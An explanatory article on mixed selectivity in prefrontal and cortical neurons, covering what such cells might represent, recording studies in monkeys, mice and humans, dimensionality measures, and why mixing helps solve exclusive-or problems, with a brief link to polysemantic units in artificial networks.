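# Mixed selectivity in biological neurons and the content of polysemantic units

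## What is mixed selectivity, and why does it raise a question about content?

A neuron has mixed selectivity when its activity depends on two or more unrelated variables, such as the object an animal is looking at and the rule it is following. Neuroscientists first defined mixed selectivity for neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that matters for flexible behavior, and have since found it in many other areas. Earl Miller, a neuroscientist at MIT, recalls in MIT's *Complex brain function depends on flexibility* that many prefrontal neurons "can't be classified in the traditional way of one message per neuron". Units in artificial neural networks can also respond to several apparently unrelated kinds of input, and researchers call such units polysemantic. People who ask what a polysemantic unit represents look to the brain for a precedent, because neuroscientists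 and philosophers have argued over the same question about neurons for longer.

### A neuron that responds to an object under one rule

Asaad, Rainer and Miller (2000), in *Task-Specific Neural Activity in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, describe a neuron of this kind. They trained two monkeys to switch between three tasks, two of which began with the same objects. In both, an object appeared on a screen for half a second, and after a one-second delay the monkey moved its eyes to one of two targets. In the object task, it had to remember the object and look at the matching one. In the associative task, it had to look left or right, depending on which direction was currently paired with the object. The tasks alternated in blocks of 100 to 200 trials, and nothing on the screen signaled the current task, so the monkey had to keep track of the rule. One neuron responded clearly when a certain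 object appeared during the associative task but showed no such response when the same object appeared during the object task.

Small differences in where the monkey looked probably don't explain changes like this. Asaad and colleagues tracked eye position continuously in seven sessions. Gaze differed between the two tasks in five of them, but the difference averaged only 0.16 of a degree, and a shift about twice that size altered the activity of just 3 of 60 cells. In all, 84 of the 305 cells distinguished between objects more strongly in one task than in the other. In *Task-Dependent Changes in Short-Term Memory in the Prefrontal Cortex*, Warden and Miller (2010) later had monkeys remember two objects in order and then either recognize the sequence or reproduce it with eye movements. Most of the neurons they recorded encoded both the task and the objects.

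What does the neuron's activity in the associative task represent? It doesn't seem to represent the object alone, because the neuron could fail to respond when the object was in plain view. It doesn't seem to represent the rule alone either, because the rule was already in force before the object appeared, and the neuron responded only when the object appeared. The activity may represent the combination of the object and the rule. Or it may represent nothing, and simply be a step in the causal chain from the monkey's eyes to its next eye movement.

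### Rates, populations, decoders and readers

A neuron's firing rate is the number of brief electrical spikes it produces per second. A task variable is anything the experimenter varies or records in a task, such as the object, the rule or the animal's choice. In *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022) define a neuron as having mixed selectivity when its activity varies with more than one parameter "as defined by the experimenter".

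Researchers often study a population, which is a group of neurons whose joint activity they treat as one point in a space with an axis for each neuron. For example, three neurons firing at 5, 12 and 8 spikes per second occupy the point (5, 12, 8). A decoder is a statistical model that researchers use to infer a variable, such as which object was on the screen, from recorded activity. A reader is a later neuron or brain area that takes the activity as input and acts on it. In the simple model that Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) use in *Mixed selectivity*, the reader is one downstream neuron that multiplies each incoming firing rate by a weight, adds the results and becomes active if the total passes a threshold.

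### Pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed selectivity

Suppose an experimenter shows a monkey object A or object B, under rule 1 or rule 2. The table gives the average firing rates, in spikes per second, of three invented cells in the four resulting conditions.

| Cell | A, rule 1 | A, rule 2 | B, rule 1 | B, rule 2 | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Linear mixed | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 0 |
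| Nonlinear mixed | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 15 |

A cell has pure selectivity if its firing rate depends on only one task variable. The pure cell in the table fires at 5 spikes per second for object A and 15 for object B under either rule. In linear mixed selectivity, the rate depends on several variables whose effects add. For the linear cell in the table, going from A to B adds 10 spikes per second under either rule, and going from rule 1 to rule 2 adds 5 with either object. In nonlinear mixed selectivity, the rate depends on several variables in a way that no sum of separate effects can reproduce. The cell in the bottom row is nonlinear because the effect of changing the rule depends on the object. The change does nothing when the object is A and adds 15 spikes per second when the object is B.

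The interaction term measures how far a cell departs from adding. If the two effects add, the rate for B under rule 2 must equal the rate for A under rule 1, plus the effect of the object, r(B,1) − r(A,1), plus the effect of the rule, r(A,2) − r(A,1). Subtracting that prediction from the actual rate leaves

interaction = r(B,2) − r(B,1) − r(A,2) + r(A,1)

which is the last rate in a row, minus the two middle ones, plus the first. For the pure cell this comes to 15 − 15 − 5 + 5 = 0, and for the linear mixed cell to 20 − 15 − 10 + 5 = 0. For the nonlinear mixed cell it comes to 20 − 5 − 5 + 5 = 15.

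Real firing rates vary from trial to trial, so researchers have to test whether an interaction is larger than chance would produce. Asaad and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which separates the effect of each variable from the effect of their combination, and counted a cell among their 84 only if the interaction was significant at the 1 percent level. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* uses regression instead. It first models each neuron's rate as a sum of two effects, then checks whether adding an interaction term improves the model. Papers also differ in what they call "mixed selectivity". *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* reserves the term for the nonlinear kind, whereas Tye and colleagues apply it to both linear and nonlinear kinds.

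A simple circuit can produce the nonlinear pattern. In the one that Tye and colleagues draw, one input neuron is selective for the cue and another for the context, and a third neuron starts to fire only when their combined current exceeds a threshold. The numbers in the table result if a cell has a resting rate of 5 spikes per second, object B and rule 2 each supply 15 units of current, and the cell adds one spike per second for every unit above a threshold of 15. Either input alone only reaches the threshold, so the rate stays at 5. Both together exceed it by 15, which raises the rate to 20. If the threshold were zero, the same cell would fire at 5 with neither input, 20 with either one and 35 with both, which is linear mixing.

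The cells also differ in how much anyone could infer from their firing rates. A rate of 15 in the pure cell means that B is on the screen. In the nonlinear cell, a rate of 20 identifies one condition, but a rate of 5 is consistent with three. The linear cell has a different average rate for each condition, but neighboring rates are only 5 spikes per second apart, so ordinary variability can make them hard to distinguish. If the rule added 10 instead of 5, a rate of 15 would fit A under rule 2 and B under rule 1 equally well. Kaufman and colleagues call such a response equivocal, and it is one reason they turn from single neurons to populations.

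### Content, vehicle and misrepresentation

None of this settles what a cell represents. Philosophers distinguish a representation's content, which is what it is about and so what would make it correct or mistaken, from its vehicle, the physical state that carries the content. In a car's fuel gauge, the vehicle is the needle's position, and when the needle is at the halfway mark, the content is that the tank is half full. If the needle is there because the float has stuck and the tank is actually empty, the gauge misrepresents the tank.

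Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, defines a representational system as any system whose function is to indicate, by its various states, how things stand with something else. The definition covers tachometers, doorbells, and a nerve cell whose firing indicates the position and orientation of an edge of light. Dretske also distinguishes what a state represents (the fuel in the tank) from how it represents it (as nearly gone), and both are in doubt for the prefrontal neuron.

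A state's content can't simply be whatever causes the state, as Martínez (2025) explains in *Mental Representation*. A red wall and a white wall under a hidden red lamp can cause the same state in an observer. If content were whatever causes the state, that state would mean "red, or white under a red lamp", which is true in both cases, and the observer could never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Likewise, the gauge needle at halfway would mean "half full, or stuck float", and a broken gauge would be as accurate as a working one. A theory of content therefore has to distinguish the causes a state is about from its other causes.

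Hacohen and Vishne point out in *Neural Representations Without Original Content* that the content of everyday representations depends at least partly on the people who make and use them. If a mechanic wires one needle to both the fuel tank and the engine thermometer, the needle's position depends on two quantities, as a mixed cell's firing does, but the mechanic can still explain what a given position is supposed to mean. Nobody designed the neuron, so the main dispute is over what could take the mechanic's place. Candidates include the neuron's biological function, whatever reads its output downstream, and the researchers' interests.

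### What a mixed cell might represent

The neuron that Asaad and colleagues recorded fails to respond during the object task, and this looks more like sensitivity to the task rule than like an error. The simplest answer is that the cell represents only the object and makes mistakes. But those mistakes would occur whenever one particular rule was in force, and the monkey needs to track that rule. They would also do the monkey no visible harm, since the monkeys got more than 90 percent of object-task trials right and the recordings come only from correct trials.

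The cell might instead represent a conjunction, "object B and rule 2". This interpretation fits the nonlinear cell in the table, which fires fast only in that condition. It also gives a clear account of misrepresentation, since a burst of firing to B under rule 1 would be a mistake. It fits the linear mixed cell much less well, because that cell fires at 15 for B under rule 1, well above its lowest rate, even though the conjunction is false.

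The disjunction "object B or rule 2" would suit a cell that fired at 5, 20, 20 and 20. (Its interaction term is −15, so it too is nonlinear.) Hacohen and Vishne accept that neural states can have disjunctive contents, but insist that a disjunctive content differs from either of its parts. A state that means "red or leftward" is correct when a green stimulus moves left, whereas a state that means "red" would be mistaken. Likewise, representing "B and rule 2" is different from representing B. But disjunctions are also where the causal shortcut went wrong. Anyone who assigns a disjunctive content needs a reason to stop at two items, because otherwise every stray cause of firing could be added to the list and the cell could never misrepresent anything.

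Alternatively, one vehicle might carry several separate contents, such as "object B" and "rule 2". Unlike the parts of the conjunction, each of these can be right or wrong on its own. If B is on the screen under rule 1, the conjunction is false, but the separate content "object B" is true. Hacohen and Vishne think neuroscientists routinely attribute several contents to a single population state, and they find this puzzling. They argue that to represent one thing is to represent only that thing, so a vehicle can have two contents only relative to two different standpoints, as an ambiguous drawing can be a rabbit to one viewer and a duck to another. They conclude that researchers' choice of focus helps to fix the content. A defender of biological functions would deny this and say that a state can have two functions, each of which fixes one content, whether or not anyone attends to them.

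The cell may also have no content of its own and only contribute to the content of a population. Hacohen and Vishne give an example with two neurons and two features of the world, X and Y. One neuron fires at X/2 + Y/2 and the other at X/2 − Y/2. If X is 10 and Y is 4, the rates are 7 and 3. The first neuron would also fire at 7 if X were 4 and Y were 10, so its rate alone doesn't determine either value. The two rates together determine both, because their sum is X and their difference is Y. If content belongs to the pair, there may be no answer to what the first neuron represents by itself.

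Finally, the cell may represent nothing. Martínez separates the question of what a representation is about from the prior question of whether a state is a representation at all, and illustrates the difference with tree rings. The number of rings in a stump correlates with the tree's age, and a forester can use them to tell its age, but nothing in the tree uses them that way. Similarly, a mixed cell's firing varies with the object and the rule, and an experimenter can use a decoder to read out either one. Whether the firing is more like the rings or the needle depends on facts that a table of firing rates leaves out. One of these is what *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) calls functionality, the part a response plays in later processing and in behavior.

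## What have recordings from prefrontal cortex found?

The best-known evidence that mixed responses matter for behavior comes from recordings of monkeys that Warden and Miller trained to remember two objects in order. Stefano Fusi's laboratory at Columbia University reanalyzed the recordings with Warden and Miller and published the results in 2013. Neuroscientists had often seen cells with mixed selectivity but had rarely analyzed them, because the responses looked disordered and were hard to interpret. Fusi's group asked what information the cells carry as a population, and whether this changes when a monkey makes a mistake.

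### Decoding a variable after removing it from single cells

The monkeys saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other, and held them in memory through a delay. In the recognition task, they then saw a second sequence and released a bar if it matched the first. In the recall task, they then saw three objects together and had to look at the two remembered objects in the order they had first appeared. The tasks alternated in blocks of 100 to 150 trials. Four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks make 24 conditions.

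Many of the 237 neurons recorded in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys showed nonlinear mixed selectivity. One cell responded mostly to objects A and D when they came second, but only in the recall task and only if object C had come first.

Researchers usually call a cell selective for a variable if its average response differs between the variable's values. Fusi's group removed this kind of selectivity from every cell by adding noise to the data until the averages matched, while preserving the differences between individual conditions. Before they added the noise, the accuracy of decoding from the whole population peaked close to 100 percent for the task and for both objects. Afterward, they could still decode all three, though accuracy for the task started at chance early in the trial and rose as the monkey had more objects to remember.

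Two invented cells show how this is possible. Across the conditions A under rule 1, A under rule 2, B under rule 1 and B under rule 2, one cell fires at 5, 15, 15 and 5 spikes per second, and the other at 5, 5, 15 and 15. Both average 10 under either rule, so neither is selective for the rule in the usual sense. But together they produce a different pair of rates in each condition, (5, 5), (15, 5), (15, 15) and (5, 15), so the pair identifies the condition, including the rule. The simple reader that Tye and colleagues describe couldn't recover the rule from these two cells, because any weighted sum of their rates has the same average under both rules, and so no threshold can separate the rules. A decoder can therefore find information that a simple downstream neuron couldn't use.

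### Counting dimensions

It is hard to count the directions in which a population's responses vary, because noise adds directions of its own. Fusi's group counted classifications instead. A binary classification assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of the 24 conditions, so there are 2²⁴ of them, or about 16.8 million. A linear classifier, which works like the simple reader above, can carry out more of them when the population's responses occupy more dimensions. If it can carry out N of them, the estimated dimensionality is

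d = log₂ N

During the delay after the second object, the estimate came close to its maximum of 24. A simulated population of pure cells, with noise matched to the real data, came in below 8. The figure is low because the two tasks need one direction and the four objects need three for each of the two positions in the sequence, which makes seven. Linear mixing can't raise this number, because adding separate effects creates no new directions.

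Fusi's group needed more than the 237 recorded cells to find where the estimate of dimensionality leveled off. They made extra cells by swapping the object labels of real cells, so the figure of 24 describes a larger population of cells that resemble the recorded ones. They also found that cells that each respond to a single condition contributed little to the high dimensionality.

### What changed when the monkeys made mistakes

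The comparison between correct and error trials uses only the recall task, because the monkeys made too few errors in the recognition task to analyze. It covers the recall task's 12 conditions and the 121 cells with enough error trials. The estimated dimensionality was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials, and differences in average firing rate or number of trials didn't explain the drop. A decoder still identified both objects as accurately on error trials as on correct ones, so the monkeys' mistakes apparently didn't come from a failure to encode what they had seen.

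Fusi's group then split each cell's response into a linear part and a nonlinear remainder. Dimensionality still differed between correct and error trials when they removed the linear part, but the difference almost vanished when they removed the nonlinear part.

This result links nonlinear mixing to the animal's behavior, which correlations with the stimulus alone can't do. But the link is still a correlation. A lapse of attention, for example, might disturb the mixed responses and also cause the mistake, without the disturbed responses contributing to it. The result is also a reason for caution about decoding, because researchers could fully decode the identity of both objects on trials where the monkey failed to act on it correctly.

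### How much of the mixing is nonlinear?

Linear mixing may be more common than nonlinear mixing. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* (Mouille, Gaillard and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from the frontal eye field, a prefrontal region that helps control gaze and attention. Two macaques did three tasks in each session. In two of the tasks, the monkey attended to one of four locations and released a bar when a marker there brightened. In the third, it remembered a location and then looked at it. During the delay, activity depended on the task alone in 32 percent of recording channels, on the location alone in 6 percent and on both in 60 percent. The two effects added linearly in 38 percent of channels and interacted nonlinearly in 22 percent.

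Each of these channels can pick up spikes from several neurons, so a pure task cell and a pure location cell near the same electrode contact could look like one linear mixed cell. They couldn't look like a nonlinear one, because neither cell's response has an interaction between task and location, and adding the responses doesn't create one. The 22 percent figure is therefore less vulnerable to this problem than the 38 percent figure. Some of the apparent selectivity for the task may also have other causes, since the markers stayed on the screen only in the attention tasks and the memory task always came last.

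### Do mixed cells fall into groups?

Neuroscientists call a population of mixed cells categorical if the cells fall into groups, with each group responding to a different combination of variables and few cells in between. In a category-free population, the combinations vary from cell to cell without forming groups.

*Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) recounts that earlier studies of rodents gave conflicting answers about whether neurons form groups. Raposo and colleagues found no groups in the posterior parietal cortex in 2014, whereas Hirokawa and colleagues found groups in the orbitofrontal cortex, a prefrontal region above the eyes, in 2019. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes the 2019 cells as tuned to confidence and reward while rats made decisions. The two studies recorded from different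 regions, so both could be right.

Posani and colleagues compared 43 regions of the mouse cortex during a single task, using public recordings of 13,733 neurons from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of neuroscience laboratories. The mice turned a wheel to move an image to the center of a screen and received water if they turned it the right way. In some blocks of trials the image appeared on the left 80 percent of the time, and in others it appeared equally often on the right.

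Posani and colleagues estimated how strongly each neuron's activity depended on eight variables, including the side and contrast of the image, the current block, the mouse's choice and the movement of its whiskers. They treated each neuron as a point in a space with eight axes and used an algorithm to sort the points from each region into clusters. Such an algorithm will group points even when there are no real clusters, so they also ran it on artificial data that had the same average and correlations but no real clusters. They counted a region as categorical only if its clusters were clearly tighter than the artificial ones.

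Only three regions showed significant clusters: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and part of the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. Clustering weakened from sensory regions toward cognitive ones, with a rank correlation of −0.63 between a region's clustering and its position in the hierarchy. The prefrontal regions showed no significant clusters even when Posani and colleagues pooled them. Clusters did appear when they pooled the unclustered regions of the whole cortex, which suggests that regions differ even though most don't contain distinct groups of neurons.

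On average, the eight variables accounted for only about 16 percent of the variation in a neuron's activity. Neurons could still form groups based on something nobody measured, such as a mouse's confidence, so the finding doesn't refute the groups that Hirokawa and colleagues reported in rats. Fusi, who led the mouse study with Liam Paninski, doesn't deny that specialized neurons exist. "They're not the rule," he says in *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute. Paninski suggests to The Transmitter that specialized neurons may have seemed more common partly because researchers who lower a single electrode into the brain can miss quieter neighboring cells that respond to a range of stimuli.

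### How grouping limits dimensionality

If all the cells in a group responded identically, a region with k groups would act like k large neurons, and its activity could vary in at most k directions. Posani and colleagues worked out the limit for looser groups. They measured dimensionality with the participation ratio (PR), which gives less weight to directions that hold little of the variation. If the groups' centers lie at random, the highest possible ratio is

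PR_max = M · k(1 + σ²)² / (1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²)

Here M is the number of conditions the region distinguishes, and σ is the spread of cells within a group, relative to the spread of the groups' centers. With 16 conditions and four groups of identical cells (σ = 0), the limit is 64/21, or about 3. If cells within groups differ as much as the centers do (σ = 1), the limit rises to 256/33, or about 7.8. In the mice, the participation ratio rose from sensory to cognitive regions, with a rank correlation of 0.75, and the formula predicted the measured values fairly well.

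Shattering dimensionality, another measure, hardly changed along the hierarchy. It is the share of all possible splits of the conditions into two equal sets for which a linear classifier can tell the sets apart. It was about 0.9 or higher in almost every region, including the sensory ones. But Posani and colleagues first merged conditions that a region didn't distinguish, which left between 5 and 16 conditions depending on the region. They also counted a split as decodable if the classifier was right 65 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. A high score therefore means that a region can separate, at least roughly, nearly any grouping of the conditions it distinguishes, but regions with similar scores may still carry different amounts of information about the task.

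### How learning changes the mixture

Many experiments on prefrontal cortex record from animals that have already learned the task, often one piece at a time. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, instead recorded from two macaques starting in their first session on a new task. The monkeys saw a blue or green stimulus and then a square or a diamond. They got a reward after blue then square or green then diamond, but not after the other two combinations. Under this exclusive-or (XOR) rule, neither color nor shape predicts the reward by itself. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the center of the screen. As they learned, they increasingly broke off unrewarded trials by looking away.

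Wójcik and colleagues recorded 376 neurons during this experiment and divided the sessions into four stages. For each neuron, they estimated selectivity for color, shape and the XOR combination of the two. They compared the population with two models. In the random model, cells have every mixture of the three selectivities, with no preferred direction. In the minimal model, cells are selective only for the XOR combination, which is all an animal needs to predict the reward.

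In the first stage, a statistical test couldn't distinguish the cells from the random model. By the fourth stage, the cells had moved away from the random model and toward the minimal one. Color and shape became harder to decode, as did the shape's width, which never mattered for the reward. The XOR combination remained as easy to decode as before. Dimensionality also fell, as measured by a decoder's average accuracy over the 35 ways to split the eight combinations of two colors, two shapes and two widths into equal halves.

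Because the XOR combination determined the reward, this change might only show that the monkeys had come to expect a reward on some trials. Wójcik and colleagues therefore introduced a new pair of colors that worked the same way as the old pair, and examined activity after the color appeared but before the shape did, when no monkey could yet predict the reward. The only useful information at that point was which shape would be rewarded, and both pairs of colors indicated this. At first, the cells mainly distinguished the new colors from the familiar ones. Their activity then came to resemble the random model, and later shifted toward the minimal one. In the first stage, a cell's preference between the two old colors was not significantly correlated with its preference between the corresponding new colors, but by the last stage the correlation had reached 0.37.

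The result counts against the idea that prefrontal cells have a fixed, random mixture of selectivities, but it doesn't show that mixed selectivity disappears with learning. Suppose a cell fires at 15 spikes per second for blue and square, 5 for blue and diamond, 5 for green and square, and 15 for green and diamond. Its interaction term is 15 − 5 − 5 + 15 = 20, so it has nonlinear mixed selectivity for color and shape. But it is also purely selective for whether the combination is rewarded. All the cells in the minimal model are of this kind, so a population can be thoroughly mixed with respect to color and shape and still be simply organized.

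### What is agreed and what is disputed

Both sides accept that many prefrontal cells respond to several variables, that researchers can decode more from a population than from its cells one at a time, and that some specialized cells exist. They disagree about how ordered the mixing is and how long that order lasts.

The monkeys in the 2013 analysis knew their tasks well, yet the estimated dimensionality was near its maximum and fell when they made errors. In the XOR experiment, dimensionality fell as the monkeys learned. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the training and the tasks. Their monkeys worked on the whole task from the first session, and the width of the shape was never relevant. Other laboratories often teach a task in parts, or switch between tasks so that the same information matters in one block and not in the next, which may favor retaining more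 of it. Another, simpler difference is that a monkey in the sequence task needed both objects, their order and the current task to respond correctly, whereas the only thing to work out in the XOR task was whether a reward was coming. Even a population that encoded only the relevant information would have had to encode much more in the sequence task.

A neural code can still be orderly when an animal switches between tasks. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (2026) reports that monkeys reused the same patterns of population activity across tasks to represent stimulus features, and did the same for movements.

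Part of the dispute is about what "dimensionality" means. Perich, writing in The Transmitter in 2026, argues that the word has no single definition, so activity can be high-dimensional and low-dimensional at once. In the mouse data, for example, sensory regions had a low participation ratio but nearly maximal shattering dimensionality. When *Nature* published the mouse study in 2026, its title had changed from "always high-dimensional" to "highly separable".

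Wójcik and colleagues moved their electrodes before every session, so they sampled new neurons each time. Their data show that the population changed over about five weeks, but not whether a cell that mixed color and shape at the start became an XOR cell by the end. Better definitions won't answer that question. Wójcik and colleagues call for experiments that follow the same neurons throughout learning.

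## Why would a brain mix variables in single cells?

The usual explanation is that mixing variables in single cells lets a readout that only weights and adds firing rates respond to combinations of those variables. Animals probably face such combinations outside the laboratory too. Tye and colleagues give the example of a mouse that smells an unfamiliar fruit on another mouse's breath, which suggests that the fruit is safe to eat. If the mouse later finds a banana and a strawberry, it should eat the one that matches the smell, a choice that depends on both the remembered smell and the fruit in front of it.

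### The exclusive-or problem

Let x and y each be 0 or 1, and suppose a reader neuron should fire when exactly one of them is 1. (The mouse's problem is the same with the answers reversed.) The reader gets input from one cell that fires at rate x and another that fires at rate y. It multiplies these rates by weights a and b, adds the results, and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold t.

| x | y | Should the reader fire? | Requirement | x + y − 2xy |
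|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 ≤ t | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | a > t | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | b > t | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | No | a + b ≤ t | 0 |

No weights can meet all four requirements. The two middle rows imply that a + b is greater than 2t. Since t can't be negative, a + b must also be greater than t, which contradicts the bottom row.

A third cell that fires only when x and y are both 1 solves the problem. Its rate is xy, and with weights of 1, 1 and −2 the reader's total becomes x + y − 2xy, as in the last column. Any threshold between 0 and 1 then gives the right answer for all four conditions. The first two cells place the conditions at the corners of a square, where no straight line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. The third cell lifts one corner out of the plane, so a flat surface can separate the pairs. A linear mixed cell wouldn't help, because the four corners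 would still lie in one plane.

With only pure cells, the share of possible classifications that a linear readout can perform shrinks as variables are added. For two binary variables, there are 16 ways to sort the four conditions into two classes, and a linear readout can perform all but exclusive-or and its negation. For three variables, it can perform only 104 of 256, and for four, only 1,882 of 65,536, which is less than 3 percent.

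A linear reader can sort its inputs in more ways when they have more dimensions. In *Why neurons mix*, Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) calculated how many dimensions each kind of cell can provide. For two variables with k values each, pure cells can provide at most 2k − 1 dimensions (counting one for the reader's threshold), whereas nonlinear mixed cells can provide up to k². If k is 10, the limits are 19 and 100. Reaching the higher limit requires cells with many different mixtures, because a hundred copies of the xy cell add only one dimension.

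An animal learning a single task doesn't need diverse mixed cells. One kind of mixed cell is enough for exclusive-or, and Tye and colleagues note that a network trained on one complex task may need only a few specific mixtures. They think diverse mixing is most useful when an animal has to switch between many tasks, or when a circuit gets little guidance about which combinations will matter. The animal can then learn a new task by changing the readout weights, without changing the mixed cells.

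Mice seem to use mixed cells for a problem of this form. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes mice that had to combine a remembered cue with a visible one to know which way to turn for a reward. Some cells in the visual, parietal and retrosplenial cortex responded to just one combination of the two cues, and a fairly small number of these cells accurately indicated the rewarded direction. The mice also needed activity in these regions to choose correctly, but silencing a region stops its pure cells along with its mixed ones, so this result doesn't isolate the contribution of mixing.

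### What mixing costs

One drawback of mixing is the number of cells it can require. A task with V two-valued variables has 2^V conditions, so maximal dimensionality with 20 variables would require about a million cells. Tye and colleagues argue that brains avoid this by mixing only what a task requires. If the 20 variables divide into two sets of 10 that never matter together, 2^10 + 2^10 = 2,048 cells would be enough.

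A second drawback is that a code that separates similar conditions may also separate things an animal should treat alike. *The sparseness of mixed selectivity neurons controls the generalization-discrimination trade-off* (Barak, Rigotti and Fusi, 2013) models a layer of neurons that receive randomly weighted input from several sources, and varies how many input patterns each neuron responds to. When neurons respond to few patterns, similar inputs activate different sets of cells, which makes them easier to tell apart. But a noisy version of a familiar input also activates a different set, so downstream neurons are less likely to recognize it. The best fraction of inputs for each neuron to respond to depended on the task, but it was close to a tenth in all the realistic cases analyzed.

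Insects face a similar tradeoff. The mushroom body, a center for smell and memory in the fly brain, has about 2,000 Kenyon cells, each of which responds to few odors. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* considers why the fly doesn't use one cell per odor. Such a code could cover only about 2,000 odors, and the fly would miss an odor whenever that odor's cell failed to respond. The fly would also lose the overlap between responses that helps it treat similar odor mixtures alike.

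The effect of noise depends on where it enters. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* describes simulations of a randomly connected network with noise added to its input. The more variables a unit's selectivity combined, the faster noise destroyed that selectivity, and the network's performance fell along with its mixed selectivity. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixing can nevertheless make a code more reliable when the noise is in the responses of the coding cells. For example, a pure code for two variables with k values each could have one cell for each value. Every condition then activates two cells, and changing one variable turns one cell off and another on. A mixed code with one cell for each combination of values activates only one cell per condition, but the same change still turns one cell off and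 another on. The nearest conditions are therefore just as far apart, with half the activity. The mixed code again needs more cells, k² compared with 2k for the pure code.

### Can a population separate conditions and still generalize?

A high-dimensional code can also support generalization. An ordinary test of a decoder uses new trials from the same conditions as its training data. To test cross-condition generalization, researchers train the decoder on some conditions and test it on others. For example, they might train it to distinguish two rules on trials with object A only, then test it on trials with object B. If it succeeds, the population encodes the rule in much the same way whichever object is present. Neuroscientists call such a code abstract.

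Three invented cells show when this works. The first fires at 10 spikes per second when x is 1, the second at 10 when y is 1, and the third at c spikes per second when exactly one of them is 1. Each cell is otherwise silent. A decoder learns to tell whether x is 1 using only the two conditions in which y is 0, and places its boundary halfway between them. This gives the three cells weights of 10, 0 and c, and a threshold of (100 + c²)/2. When y is 1, the weighted sum of the cells' firing rates should be below the threshold if x is 0 and above it if x is 1.

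| c | Threshold | Total for x = 0, y = 1 | Total for x = 1, y = 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58 | 16 | 100 | Both right |
| 20 | 250 | 400 | 100 | Both wrong |

In both cases, the population has three dimensions and a linear decoder can solve exclusive-or. Generalization depends on how strong the nonlinear response is relative to the others. When it is weak, the square is only slightly bent, and what the decoder learns on one side holds on the other. But exclusive-or then depends on a difference of 4 spikes per second, which noise can easily hide.

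*The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) looked for this arrangement in monkeys. The monkeys saw one of four images and had to hold or release a button. The correct action for each image, and whether it earned a reward, depended on which of two contexts applied. The context changed without warning, so the monkeys had to infer it. Populations of neurons in the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus passed the cross-condition test for several variables at once. Their shattering dimensionality was also high, so a linear classifier could divide the eight conditions in many other ways. The geometry changed during the trial and with the monkeys' performance. Bernardi and colleagues also trained artificial networks on a simulated task, and these developed a similar geometry.

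Abstraction therefore doesn't require pure cells. Linear mixed cells tilt the square without bending it, and a population can pass the generalization test even if some of its cells are nonlinear, so we can infer little about any one cell's selectivity from a decoder's success in generalizing.

Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024), in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, found a closer link to behavior. They recorded from neurosurgical patients doing a similar task, in which the correct response to every image reversed when a hidden context changed. A patient who noticed that one response had become wrong could infer that the others had changed too. The researchers compared sessions in which patients made this inference with sessions in which they didn't. Of the regions recorded (the hippocampus, amygdala, medial frontal cortex and ventral temporal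 cortex), only the hippocampus encoded several task variables in an abstract format at once, and only after patients had learned to make the inference. The geometry of this code was similar whether patients learned by trial and error or from spoken instructions. Because the evidence is correlational, it can't show whether the abstract code made the inference possible or resulted from it.

### Is mixing a by-product of random wiring?

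Mixed selectivity might also arise without being useful for anything. A typical unit in an artificial network applies a nonlinear function to the sum of its inputs. Tye and colleagues call mixing "almost unavoidable" in such units if the inputs carry different signals. (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), discusses "incidental polysemanticity" in artificial networks.) Neurons are nonlinear too, and many prefrontal cells receive input from a wide range of other areas.

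Somashekar and Bhalla (2025), in *Discriminating neural ensemble patterns through dendritic computations*, estimated how often several signals would arrive by chance on the same short stretch of a neuron's branches, where they can reinforce each other. In one of their cortical models, each input neuron has a 20 percent chance of contacting a given cell, whose branches total about 10,000 micrometers. A group of 100 neurons therefore makes about 20 contacts on the cell, or an average of 0.02 per 10-micrometer stretch. The chance that four such groups all reach the same stretch is about 0.02⁴, or 1.6 in 10 million. But each cell has 1,000 such stretches, so this should happen in about 16 of every 100,000 cells. Somashekar and Bhalla add that this convergence noticeably affects a cell's firing only if the branches respond very nonlinearly and there is little background activity.

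Random wiring can thus produce mixed cells, but it may not produce as many as the prefrontal cortex contains. Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues tested this in *Hebbian Learning in a Random Network Captures Selectivity Properties* (2017), using Warden and Miller's recordings. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues had used the same recordings to measure dimensionality in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013). Lindsay's team analyzed 90 cells during the last 900 milliseconds of the delay after the second object. Their model had groups of input neurons that each stood for one value of a task variable, such as "object A came first". Each input neuron had a 25 percent chance of connecting to a given model prefrontal cell, with a random strength. They adjusted the model's noise to match the data, because noise affects how many cells pass a statistical test for selectivity.

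The real cells showed significantly more nonlinear mixed selectivity than the random model, and their preferences were somewhat more structured. Lindsay and colleagues then added Hebbian learning to the model, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. With this change, the model matched the cells' level of mixed selectivity, as well as their noise, clustering and distribution of selectivities. Of the two versions of the learning rule they tried, the simpler and more biologically plausible one fit better.

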